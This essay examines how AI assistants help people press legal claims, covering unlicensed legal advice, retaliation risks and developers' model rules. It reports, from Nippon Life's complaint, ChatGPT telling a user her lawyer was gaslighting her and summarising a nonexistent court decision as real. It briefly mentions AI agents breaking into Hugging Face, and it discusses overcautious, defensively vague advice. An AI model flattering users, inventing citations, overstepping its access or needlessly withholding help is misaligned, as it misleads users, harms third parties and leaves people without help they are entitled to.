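Some governments have already responded to surges in requests linked to AI. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 recent surges in claims, complaints and other requests to governments in 11 jurisdictions. They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had linked the surge to AI. Those links don't prove that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT came out. Governments had responded in 56% of the cases. In 21 cases they brought in AI tools, and in 14 they made it harder to submit a request.

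Extra hurdles are quick to introduce and usually work, but they put off poorer and less confident people most. Australia, for example, has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. A fee meant to deter AI-written requests would also apply to people who write their own. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern states often make procedures difficult on purpose to ration demand. If AI removes that difficulty, governments have to pay for more capacity or ration demand in some other way.

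The harm depends greatly on which claims the assistant encourages. Suppose a complaints office can examine 1,000 cases a month and receives 800, all of them sound. If assistants bring in another 200 sound complaints from people who would have stayed silent, the office can still examine every one. If they also bring in 1,000 weak complaints and the office picks cases at random, it will examine only half of the total, including about 500 sound complaints, down from 800 before anyone used AI. Because the weak complaints cause this damage, candid advice before drafting might help prevent it, but a softer tone would not.

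Threats can lose their value in a similar way if assistants add them to every letter. Suppose 100 tenants write to a landlord, 10 of them say they intend to sue, and 8 of those do. The landlord would be foolish to ignore such a threat. If an assistant puts the same threat into all 100 letters and 20 tenants sue, 80 of the threats are bluffs, and the landlord may reasonably wait to see what happens. The tenants who meant it are worse off as a result. An assistant should therefore mention a lawsuit only when the user intends one.

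When many people use assistants to assert their rights, people who never use one can benefit too. The imaginary company that wrongly kept 50 deposits would lose money if 20 tenants, rather than five, sued and won the maximum. It would then be better off returning every deposit on time, including those of tenants who would never have complained. If assistants wrote millions of letters that were soft by default, the effect could be the opposite, because companies would learn that most complaints go away.

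### Who decides whether to press?

Lawyers already share this decision with their clients. Under the Model Rules, the client decides whether to settle. According to the official comment, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Practical Application of Rules and Research*, clients normally defer to the lawyer on technical and legal matters, while lawyers usually defer to the client on expense and "concern for third persons who might be adversely affected".

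An assistant and a user could divide the work the same way. The assistant knows more than most users about deadlines and the usual form of a letter, and it should say plainly whether a claim looks strong. The tenant knows whether she can face a hearing, and whether the landlord has just lost his wife. If she would rather let him keep the money, that is her decision, and the assistant should not argue her out of it for the sake of other tenants. Nor should it put a threat to sue in her letter because tenants in general would benefit from a tougher reputation.

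An employee can only decide whether to use a right if she has heard of it. If an assistant leaves the 21-day rule out of her letter without telling her, it has in effect decided for her, and she is unlikely to notice. She can delete a sentence about the deadline if she doesn't want it. This is a reason to mention the right, but not always in the letter, since a worried employee might send a draft without reading it closely. The assistant can explain the right in the chat and let her choose whether to raise it with her employer.

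A tenant can decide how to pursue her own claim, but she can't authorize the assistant to deceive her landlord. If she insists on including a false sentence in her letter, the assistant should leave it out, tell her so, and help with the rest.

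## What do the law and developers' own rules allow?

In most American states, someone who gives legal advice without a licence may be breaking the law, even if the advice is good. Lawyers call this the unauthorized practice of law. These rules allow the tenant with the missing deposit to write her own letters and argue her own case. It is less clear whether a company breaks them when its chatbot tells her what to write.

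### Legal information and legal advice

American courts generally distinguish legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice. Information, such as "California landlords have 21 days to return a deposit", is the same for every reader. Advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends an action, as in "Your landlord missed the deadline on 22 September, so ask for the full $2,000 and sue if he doesn't pay." A court clerk can explain how to file a small claim but can't tell a tenant whether she should.

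An assistant that gave only general information would be much less useful. The tenant could read a leaflet about deposits and still not realise that her landlord's deadline had passed. To write the letter asserting her rights, the assistant has to apply the rule to her dates, work out the sum and suggest a next step, which is close to what a lawyer would do.

Legal definitions of practising law can be very broad. Illinois's highest court has said that it includes preparing "legal instruments of all kinds" and, in general, advising clients on legal matters. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) traces the rules to a narrower concern. In 1841 the Illinois court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it, and explained that the licensing law protected people from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Other states were less strict, and in 1842 New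 Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law. Later in the century, corporations began to compete with lawyers for paperwork outside court, and in 1917 Illinois barred them from providing legal services to customers.

Lawmakers have loosened such rules for software before. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people complete legal forms, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature changed the law to allow these programs, provided they state clearly that they don't replace a lawyer.

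### A settled claim and more than 80 filings

The American case that bears most directly on chatbots is *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI*, which the insurer filed in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The following account of ChatGPT's role comes from the insurer's complaint (Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, 2026), and no court has decided whether it is true.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon through her job. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* and Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, call her a former employee of the insurer, but according to the complaint she worked for Nippon Express USA, which had bought the policy. In 2019 the insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled,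 and she sued a year later. In a January 2024 settlement, she accepted a payment, gave up all further claims about the policy and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which barred her from bringing the same claim again.

A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement because it might rest on errors and missing documents. He disagreed and reminded her of what she had signed. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT concluded he was. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon, had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case. The motion argued that her lawyer had pressured her to sign a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only afterwards.

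The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Kalish puts her filings at over 60, but the counts in the complaint add up to more than 80 across the two cases, plus a subpoena that gave Nippon five days to hand over documents in a case that had been closed for a year. One filing cited a 2013 federal decision that doesn't exist, and Nippon says that ChatGPT, when asked about the decision, summarised it as if it were real. In another, she demanded medical proof from Nippon's lawyer, who had been in an accident, after the judge had already given him more time. She also accused him of forgery.

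Nippon says all this cost it about $300,000. It wants that sum back, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

Some of Nippon's evidence about ChatGPT's role is indirect. Nippon cites the formatting and rhythm of the filings and a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. But in court papers Dela Torre has described ChatGPT as a tool for people like her, so she likely used it a good deal.

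Her wish to reopen the case was understandable. Federal Rule 60(b) lets a judge reopen a finished case for a few reasons, including new evidence and fraud. The request must usually be filed within a year, and she filed hers two days before that deadline. It also made sense to ask someone else for help, since her complaint was about her own lawyer. But the rule's fraud provision covers misconduct by the opposing party, and her motion accused her own side.

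An assistant could have told her that there was a way to reopen the case, but that the release made it very hard to use and regret was not a ground for reopening. It could also have suggested that a different lawyer read the agreement. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT instead judged the tone of an email, which had no bearing on whether the settlement was binding.

### Who is responsible for the filings?

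Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her misuse the courts to harass Nippon, and practised law without a licence. For the first claim, Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement. It argues that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre described the agreement to ChatGPT. It adds that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people engaged, and that the legal help served this purpose.

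In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that users agree not to rely on it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI says Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were any good. It also says ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require.

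Kalish thinks OpenAI is contradicting itself, because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice". The two positions don't really conflict, since a book of legal forms can help people get justice even though a book has no knowledge. But the comparison is weaker when the product reads a lawyer's email, tells the client not to trust it and drafts the next motion.

Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, as any manufacturer would be, and that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model. It alleged that OpenAI knew about these particular chats through its monitoring systems. It also cited legal scholars who found that AI agents behave in ways the law usually treats as signs of intent, such as persisting and adapting. OpenAI answered that persistence isn't enough and that intent depends on whether the AI desired the outcome. Nippon then pointed out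 that OpenAI itself had described the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

The claim about the settlement looks hard to prove, because the fact that OpenAI scans chats for abuse doesn't show that anyone there knew one user had signed a release. The licensing claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew. Kalish believes that a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken Illinois law, because the exemption covers only people who represent themselves. But Nippon sued under the older statute, written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 ban on law practice by corporations, which seems to fit OpenAI better. The court could therefore reject Nippon's claim without deciding whether a company's chatbot may give legal advice. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026.

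A broad win for Nippon could restrict useful help as well as harmful help. An order against practising law in Illinois might stop ChatGPT from telling a tenant in Chicago that her landlord is late returning her deposit, since that also applies the law to her facts. Most of the harm Nippon describes came from a long series of court filings after a judge had said no. Courts can deal with such filings more directly by penalising the person who files them or requiring permission for further motions, though the other side may have spent a lot on lawyers by then.

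### Helpers without a licence

Upsolve, an American non-profit, tested whether a state may stop unlicensed people from giving simple legal advice for free. It wanted to train volunteers, including a pastor in the Bronx, to advise New Yorkers whom debt collectors had sued. The volunteers would explain how to fill in the state's short form for answering a lawsuit, which is enough to avoid an automatic loss. This counts as legal advice under New York law, so the volunteers risked prosecution.

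Upsolve sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, arguing that the ban violated the volunteers' right to free speech. A federal judge agreed in 2022 and let the programme start. In September 2025 an appeals court overturned that order in *Upsolve v. James*. It agreed that the law restricts speech, but sent the case back because it held that the judge had applied too strict a test. Under the less strict test, the state has to show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

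The ruling helps AI companies only a little. If a pastor's advice is speech, a state needs some justification for banning it, and the high rate of default judgments in debt cases makes a ban on help with a simple form harder to defend. But the state only has to pass the easier test, and the case concerned trained people following a guide for one kind of lawsuit. A general chatbot gives advice on all kinds of subjects, and judges may not treat its output as anyone's speech.

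Regulators can also act against misleading marketing. DoNotPay, an American subscription service that wrote complaints and legal documents, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. An order that became final in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The order also bars the company from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without evidence, but it doesn't forbid it to write letters. An assistant that helps with a deposit letter should likewise not tell the tenant that the draft is as good as a lawyer's, since nobody has established that.

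*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that when Nippon sued, New York's legislature was considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. A ban on posing as a lawyer would still allow the deposit letter, because the tenant signs it and the assistant never says it is a lawyer. A ban on giving any advice that would require a licence would be much more restrictive, and could limit assistants to the kind of general information found in leaflets.

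### England and Wales

In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice and charge for it. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities for authorised people, including speaking for someone in court and conducting a court case on their behalf. Calling oneself a solicitor without being one is an offence, but explaining the law or drafting a letter to a landlord is not. An AI agent that started and ran a court claim for a tenant might be doing reserved work.

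This freedom leaves chatbot users with less protection if the advice is bad. They can't complain to the Legal Ombudsman, as a solicitor's client can, or rely on the insurance that usually covers a solicitor's mistakes.

Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, describes a tenant who came to a student housing clinic at the University of Sussex with nine legal grounds against her landlord, including missing safety certificates, removed furniture and noise. The clinic believed AI had helped her find them. The problems were real, but only her deposit claim was still feasible. Bouzekrai, a law student, concludes that the tenant had needed someone to tell her what the law could actually do for her. This is one case, from a clinic that sees people whose problems have not been solved, but it suggests that telling users which claims will probably fail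 is more useful than listing every possible claim. A letter making only the deposit claim would also be shorter and more convincing.

AI can also provide legal help through a regulated law firm. In 2025 the regulator for solicitors authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Human solicitors remain accountable for its work, and the regulator said the system would not suggest case law, because invented cases are a known danger. A similar service could help tenants recover deposits, if a firm found it profitable to offer one.

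### Can the other side read the chat?

People can usually refuse to reveal confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice, under a rule called attorney-client privilege. American law also gives some protection to "work product", meaning material that someone prepares because of a lawsuit. Bouzekrai warns that chats with ChatGPT have no such protection and could become evidence. Two American rulings from February 2026 suggest that whether chats with AI are protected depends on who is using it and why.

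In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman charged with fraud already had lawyers when he used Claude to work through his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use the resulting documents. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy didn't promise confidentiality. The documents weren't protected as work product either, because the businessman's lawyers had not directed him to create them.

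In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a worker in Michigan was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the employer demanded records of her AI use. The judge refused the demand because he treated the material as work product and held that giving information to ChatGPT was not the same as giving it to an opponent.

The Michigan ruling is more favorable to people without lawyers, since they are preparing their own cases. But neither decision binds other courts, and work-product protection covers only material prepared for a current or expected lawsuit, so a tenant's first question about why her deposit is late may not qualify.

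An assistant should warn users about this when it matters, in a sentence or two. The best time is before a user pastes in a lawyer's email, because sharing the email could remove its legal protection. Dela Torre is said to have pasted in such an email. The assistant should also give an early warning to an employee who expects to sue over a dismissal. The risk is small in the deposit dispute, because California's small claims courts don't allow the parties to demand documents from each other before the hearing.

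The warning shouldn't frighten people into hiding facts from the assistant. If the tenant doesn't mention the burns in the carpet, her letter will claim too much. An assistant also shouldn't suggest deleting the chat once a lawsuit is likely, because a court may treat that as destroying evidence. Someone with damaging facts and a lot at stake should talk to a lawyer before telling the assistant about them.

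### OpenAI's usage policy and Model Spec

OpenAI has separate rules for people who use its products and for how its models should behave. The rules for users, called its usage policies, were revised on 29 October 2025. They prohibit using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America treats this as a new ban and says that OpenAI knowingly allowed legal help until then. But earlier policies had a similar restriction, at least for companies building products on OpenAI's models.

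Read naturally, the policy forbids a business from selling AI legal advice with no lawyer involved. How it applies to a tenant who asks about her own deposit is less clear, because she is receiving advice rather than providing it. OpenAI told the court that Dela Torre was entitled to use ChatGPT for her case.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

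OpenAI's guidance on intent is closely related to the problem of the deposit letter. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model which only follows instructions literally, or "optimizes for immediate approval", will fail people where they most need help. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to information or consequences she has overlooked, and raise them with her. It should not treat its guess about what she would eventually choose as a choice she has made.

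OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The same could be true of the tenant who wants to call her landlord a thief and demand $10,000, so ChatGPT should point out that the figure has no basis and offer a better letter. The same reasoning applies to a timid email. A tenant who writes "no rush at all" may regret it just as much when she learns that the 21-day deadline has passed, so the assistant should tell her about the deadline before she sends the email. A model trained mainly on examples about anger might soften every message it helps a user reconsider.

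Mowshowitz makes a similar but broader criticism, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An unclear request for a letter about a deposit would be a good addition, because the request's tone, whether angry or polite, doesn't settle what the letter should demand.

OpenAI also limits how far a model may act on its own view of the public good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that OpenAI would otherwise be judging moral questions for everyone. ChatGPT therefore shouldn't quietly weaken a tenant's letter to spare busy courts, or strengthen it to punish landlords in general. This is nearly the opposite of William Simon's view that lawyers should seek to do justice.

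The landlord's interests still carry some weight. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that care means attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant professional norms. But those norms differ greatly between professions. A tenant's lawyer would leave out facts that help the landlord, while a mediator would try to be fair to both. A model could follow either approach and seem to be acting with care.

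A company's own legal risk can also affect the answer. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims. That is understandable for a company that insurers sue, but it could make a model vaguer about the law than the user needs. This would hurt a tenant who gets a long disclaimer instead of the 21-day rule.

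### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz sees this as the main contrast with OpenAI's document, which relies more on rules of action. Anthropic hopes Claude will give frank advice, fitted to the person's situation and "based in real care rather than defensive caution", and it treats needless caution as a real downside. This supports telling the tenant plainly that her claim looks strong and writing the letter, rather than sending her to a lawyer over $2,000, which would usually be defensive.

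On flattery, Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It lists "giving honest opinions rather than telling people what they want to hear" among the habits of a good professional. Under that standard, Claude should have told someone in Dela Torre's position that her lawyer appeared to be right about the release, even if his email was cold.

The same list includes "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf". A principal is someone whose instructions Claude acts on, such as the tenant, and the landlord is a third party. Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude cover Claude's own sincere assertions, so arguing one side in a letter that the tenant signs doesn't count as lying. The duty not to deceive the landlord still rules out an invented photograph or a threat the tenant doesn't mean to carry out. "Harming" is hard to apply, because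 the landlord will be $2,000 worse off if the letter works and may be frightened by it. Presumably Anthropic doesn't mean to include making him return money he owes, but a cautious model could read the rule that way and soften the demand.

Businesses that build on Claude can limit what it does, as developers can with OpenAI's models. An insurer could restrict its chatbot to questions about its own forms. Anthropic says that Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. A patient who asked that chatbot about an outside review should at least learn that she needs to ask somebody else. This safeguard may not help a patient who doesn't ask because she has never heard of outside review.

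Neither company's document specifies how firm a letter should be when the user hasn't said. OpenAI's guidance on unclear requests favours covering the likely possibilities or asking a question, and Anthropic relies on Claude's judgment about what the person needs. Under either document, a model could write a warm note for the tenant, as long as it also told her about the deadline, or it could write the firm letter and offer to soften it.

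## When should an assistant advise pressing a claim, and when holding back?

The tenant with the missing deposit has an easy decision, because she has moved out and her claim is strong and cheap to pursue. Suppose a former neighbour still rents from the same landlord, who raised her rent above California's legal cap and overcharged her by $2,000. The neighbour is owed the same sum, but she could lose her home if she sends the landlord a letter.

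### What should change the advice

Whether to advise pressing a claim depends most on the claim's merit. An assistant rarely knows enough to judge merit outright, so it should give a conditional answer that includes whatever would defeat the claim, such as "If you owed no rent and left no damage, he owes you the full $2,000."

Evidence becomes more important as a dispute goes on. The landlord already knows whether he sent a statement of deductions, so the tenant doesn't need to prove that to him, but she may need to prove the state of the flat to a judge. Evidence is easier to collect before anyone is angry. An employee who complains on Monday could lose access to the rota app by Friday. The assistant should suggest that she save her payslips and write down her hours before she complains.

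The amount at stake includes future losses, as when an employee is underpaid by $50 every week. The assistant should also weigh the risks of pressing a claim. Filing a small claim for $2,000 in California costs $50, and a plaintiff who loses can't appeal. A counterclaim may be the bigger risk, since a landlord who hasn't pursued a month's unpaid rent may demand it once the tenant threatens to sue.

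Deadlines limit how long a user can wait before pressing a claim. California gives the tenant years to sue over her deposit, so she has time to try a friendly message first. A British worker who wants interim relief after a dismissal must apply within seven days, which is too short to try that first.

The user's aim can outweigh all of this. She may want the money, a repair, a good reference or just an end to the matter, and the assistant can find out only by asking.

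### How often do employers and landlords retaliate?

Retaliation at work seems common enough that an assistant should raise it before drafting a complaint to an employer. For *Compliance and the Complaint Gap*, Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 980 hourly workers at 98 large retail and food companies in California. In the previous year, 91% had experienced an apparent violation of the state's rules on pay, sick leave or breaks. Only 22% of those workers complained to anyone, usually a supervisor or manager.

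Of those who complained, 53% reported retaliation. Employers cut hours for 23%, gave worse tasks to 22% and gave worse schedules to 19%. Only 32% agreed that complaining had improved their own working conditions.

A survey of current employees misses anyone who lost a job for complaining, so the researchers also surveyed 74 unemployed people who had left one of these companies within the past year. Among those who had complained, 67% reported retaliation, but that group can't have been larger than about 23 people.

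These figures may overstate how often a complaint causes harm, because managers in shops and restaurants often change people's hours and the survey relied on workers' own judgment of the reason. It also has no matching figure for workers who kept quiet. But the rate is not far from the 43% in a 2009 survey cited by Rutgers (2019). Workers who kept quiet may also have underestimated the danger. Only 9% of them had worried about getting a worse schedule, about half the share of complainers who said they got one.

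The housing charity Shelter commissioned a survey of 2,006 private renters in England and published the results in *Private renters who complain about disrepair* (2023). Of those who had complained to a landlord, letting agent or council in the previous three years, 21% had also faced eviction or been threatened with it, compared with 8% of those who had not complained. A quarter of renters had not asked for repairs because they feared eviction.

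These answers don't show the order of events, so some tenants may have complained only after a threat of eviction. Bad landlords also give tenants more to complain about and may evict people more readily for other reasons.

Formal complaints appeared even more dangerous. Citizens Advice's *Touch and go*, from 2018, found that tenants who complained to a council or redress scheme had a 46% chance of receiving a "no-fault" eviction notice within six months. Tenants probably make these complaints when relations with the landlord have already broken down, so the complaints probably don't cause all of these notices. But some cases are hard to explain any other way. The charity's press release, carried by WiredGov, describes a family who received notice the day before a council officer was due to inspect a leak.

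None of these studies compared firm complaints with gentle ones. An employer who resents any question about pay may punish a timid email as readily as a letter citing the Labor Code. His staff would be safer waiting or complaining through a union. Softening the draft would remove its legal content without reducing the risk.

### How well does the law protect people who complain?

Most retaliation of this kind is illegal in California. Under one statute listed in the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, an employer who punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected complaint must show that the complaint was not the reason. The penalty can reach $10,000, and the worker usually has a year to report the retaliation.

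Enforcement against employer retaliation in California has been slow and uncertain. The Labor Commissioner's Office received 6,063 complaints in 2021 and accepted 2,067 for investigation, according to its *2021 Retaliation Complaint Report*. It issued 237 decisions, of which nine favoured the worker.

That 4% rate makes workers' chances look worse than they were. The agency also reached 414 settlements before any decision, worth about $3.3 million in total, or $7,900 each on average. These equalled about a quarter of the 1,579 cases it closed in 2021. The 90-day rule came later and may have helped workers, but delay remained a problem. CalMatters (2023) reported a backlog of 4,878 retaliation claims by April 2023. It also described four Los Angeles restaurant workers who lost their jobs after going on strike. After two years of appeals, a hearing officer awarded them back pay and ruled that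 they should be rehired.

Help can also come quickly. The 2021 report describes a man whose employer fired him after he called in sick with symptoms related to a Covid vaccine. He phoned the agency the next day. An official called the employer to explain the sick-leave law, and the employer offered him his job back.

The National Employment Law Project found in 2019 that six states, including Texas and Georgia, had no state law protecting workers from retaliation when they challenge wage theft. Federal law still protects many workers in those states, but an assistant should check the law in the user's state before reassuring her about retaliation.

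California Civil Code section 1942.5, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), bars landlords from retaliating against a tenant who complains about the condition of her home. For 180 days after the complaint, the landlord may not evict her, raise the rent or cut services for that reason. This protection applies only if she isn't in default on her rent, so a tenant who stops paying to force a repair may lose it. Suing over a retaliatory eviction is also risky because the losing side must pay the winner's reasonable legal fees if either party asked for fees at the start of the case, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

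A 2015 law in England was meant to stop landlords from evicting tenants who complained, but only 10% of council environmental health officers told Citizens Advice that these evictions had become less common. The protection applied only after the council served a formal notice on the landlord, which councils rarely did.

The government has since banned no-fault evictions. Since 1 May 2026, English landlords have needed a reason from an official list to evict a tenant (Zoopla, *Renters' Rights Act comes into law*). They can also raise the rent only once every 12 months (Lahoti, 2026, *Challenging a rent increase*). An assistant that quoted the 46% figure to an English tenant today could frighten her out of making a reasonable complaint. Nobody yet knows how much the risk has fallen, since a landlord can still hide the real reason for an eviction behind a valid one, such as wanting to sell.

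A clear written complaint can make retaliation easier to prove. California's Labor Commissioner looks for facts showing that the worker used a legal right, that the employer knew, that the employer then harmed her, and that the complaint was the reason. A dated email saying "I was not paid for my shift on 14 November and am asking for those wages" helps show the first two, while "Just checking in about my hours!" may not help with either. If an employee has decided to complain, a vague email could anger her employer just as much and leave her with less evidence.

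Asserting a right politely can still lead to retaliation. The California Labor Commissioner's Office describes a 2025 case in which Jessica Delgado told her employer that she intended to report it to the agency. The company suspended and then fired her, accusing her of making threats. The state recovered $40,460.

### What a soft letter can give away

The risks of a soft letter are easier to miss, because nobody gets angry and the user may never learn what she lost.

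People often apologise to sound friendly. If a tenant writes "Sorry about the state of the kitchen", the landlord has written support for a cleaning charge. American courts usually don't let one side use the other's settlement offer to prove that a claim is valid, but an apology in an ordinary email isn't an offer. An assistant that adds "I'm sorry for any inconvenience" to every letter should at least make sure the apology doesn't concern a disputed fact.

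A patient can weaken her position by writing "I know I owe this and will pay when I can" about an old hospital bill. In California, a signed written promise to pay can restart the time limit for suing over a debt, even after that limit has expired. The patient can ask for an itemised bill or a payment plan without admitting she owes the whole sum.

Users can also settle by accident. Suppose the landlord offers $500 "in full and final settlement" and the tenant replies, "That's great, thank you so much!" She has probably given up the other $1,500. If she wants to keep her claim, she could thank him for the offer and say she would accept the $500 only as part payment. Writing "no rush at all" could also hurt her, because the landlord may use it to argue against extra damages for bad faith.

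Friendly exchanges can also run past a legal deadline. A phone call to an insurer's helpline may not count as an appeal, and talking to an opponent usually doesn't stop the time limit for a lawsuit unless the opponent agrees to that in writing. When a user prefers a gentle letter, the assistant should tell her in the chat the last safe date for taking formal action.

One sentence in the letter can prevent several of these problems: "I'm happy to discuss this, but I'm not giving up any part of my claim."

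### Which threats can break the law?

A person may generally tell an opponent that she will sue over the claim she is making, provided she means it. She can usually also safely say that she will complain to the agency that handles such disputes. But demanding money in return for keeping quiet about a crime can be a crime.

California's extortion law covers threats to accuse someone of a crime, expose a damaging secret or report someone's immigration status to get money. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that a lawyer's demand letter was extortion because he had threatened to publicise a criminal accusation unless the other side paid. The court stressed that the facts were extreme, but it also said that such a threat can be extortion even if the accusation is true.

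The aggressive letter about the deposit could cause this problem, since it ties a threat of arrest to a payment. A calmer sentence could be just as dangerous, and an assistant that checks only for rude words would miss it. An example is "Return my deposit or I'll tell the tax office about the rent you take in cash." The tenant may be free to report a tax offence, but she shouldn't offer to keep quiet about it for $2,000.

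Similarly, in English law, demanding money with menaces is blackmail unless the person believes both that she has reasonable grounds for the demand and that the threat is a proper way to support it.

Stronger parties also make unlawful threats. *Understanding Retaliation*, from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, tells workers that employers are not allowed to threaten them with a false police report or a call to immigration authorities. A user who receives such a threat should keep the message and speak to an adviser before replying.

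### Calculating whether a firm letter is worth the risk

A short calculation can show how much retaliation risk a claim is worth. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a tenant has a $2,000 claim, and a firm letter raises the chance of payment by 20 percentage points compared with a friendly one. The firm letter gains the tenant an average of 0.20 × $2,000 = $400. If retaliation would cost the tenant $6,000 in moving expenses and higher rent, the firm letter is worth sending only when it raises the chance of retaliation by less than $400 ÷ $6,000, or about 6.7 percentage points.

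The firm letter adds almost no risk for the tenant who has moved out. The landlord can't evict her, though he could still give her a bad reference. She should send the letter unless she has another reason not to.

For the neighbour who still lives there, the risk of retaliation may decide whether the firm letter is worth sending. If the letter raises that risk by 3 percentage points, it costs her $180 on average and leaves her $220 better off, but if it raises the risk by 10 points, it costs her $600 and leaves her $200 worse off. Nobody has measured which increase is closer to the truth.

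In general, a firm letter is worth sending if

Δp × V > Δr × R + C

Here Δp is how much the letter raises the chance of success compared with the alternative, and V is the value of the claim. Δr is how much the letter raises the chance of retaliation, R is the loss if retaliation happens, and C is any other extra cost, such as a filing fee. If C is zero, the letter breaks even when Δr = Δp × V ÷ R.

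Shelter found a gap of 13 points between tenants who complained and those who did not, almost twice the 6.7-point limit in this example. It would be a mistake to use Shelter's figures for Δr, because they compare complaining with silence, include threats that came to nothing, and probably reflect the kind of landlord as well as the complaint. But they suggest that a risk of 6.7 points is plausible for someone still renting.

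A tenant can accept more risk when more is at stake. If the neighbour's complaint is about mould that makes her child ill, and solving it is worth $10,000 to her, the same 20 points are worth $2,000 and she can accept up to 33 points of added risk. Good legal protection also raises the limit. If a third of tenants who suffered retaliation later recovered the full $6,000, the average loss would fall to $4,000 and the limit for the smaller claim would rise to 10 points. The tenant would still have to find somewhere to live while she waited for the money.

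The formula averages losses, so it doesn't show how badly some people would suffer. Losing $6,000 could leave one tenant in debt for a year and another homeless. The formula also leaves out stress, self-respect and any benefit to other tenants.

The formula also compares only two letters sent today, when the user may have better options. She could send a friendly letter now and a firm one in two weeks. The neighbour might do even better by saving her rent receipts and claiming the $2,000 after she moves out but before the time limit. Waiting would avoid most of the retaliation risk and keep most of the claim.

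An assistant should not make up probabilities for a real user and present the result as a finding. It can turn the calculation into a question: "If there were a one-in-fifteen chance that your landlord would refuse to renew your lease over this, would you still send it?" One in fifteen is the same 6.7%, but the user judges for herself how much she fears losing the flat.

### From a request to a court

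Most disputes can be escalated in steps, each applying more pressure and usually costing more than the last. A user should normally begin with the mildest step that could work and set a date for the next one. If a deadline is close, she should skip ahead. The table shows how the steps might look in California.

| Step | Missing deposit | Insurance denial | Unpaid wages | Hospital bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
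| Request | Message asking for the money | Call to learn the exact reason | Question to payroll about specific shifts | Request for an itemised bill |
| Letter citing the law | Demand under section 1950.5 | Usually combined with the appeal | List of dates, hours and sums owed | Dispute over named charges, or application for financial help |
| Internal appeal | Usually none | Formal complaint to the insurer | Human resources or union | Billing manager |
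| Regulator or ombudsman | No state agency decides the claim | Independent Medical Review | Labor Commissioner | State hospital-bill complaint programme |
| Court | Small claims | Lawsuit, usually with a lawyer | Small claims or ordinary civil court | Usually only if the hospital sues |

#### The deposit

The landlord has already missed his deadline, so the tenant can skip the friendly request. LAFLA (2022), the Los Angeles legal-aid organisation, says tenants typically give a landlord 7 to 14 days to respond before they sue. LAFLA has a second template for tenants who received a statement but dispute the deductions. That template would suit the tenant with the burned carpet better than a demand for $6,000.

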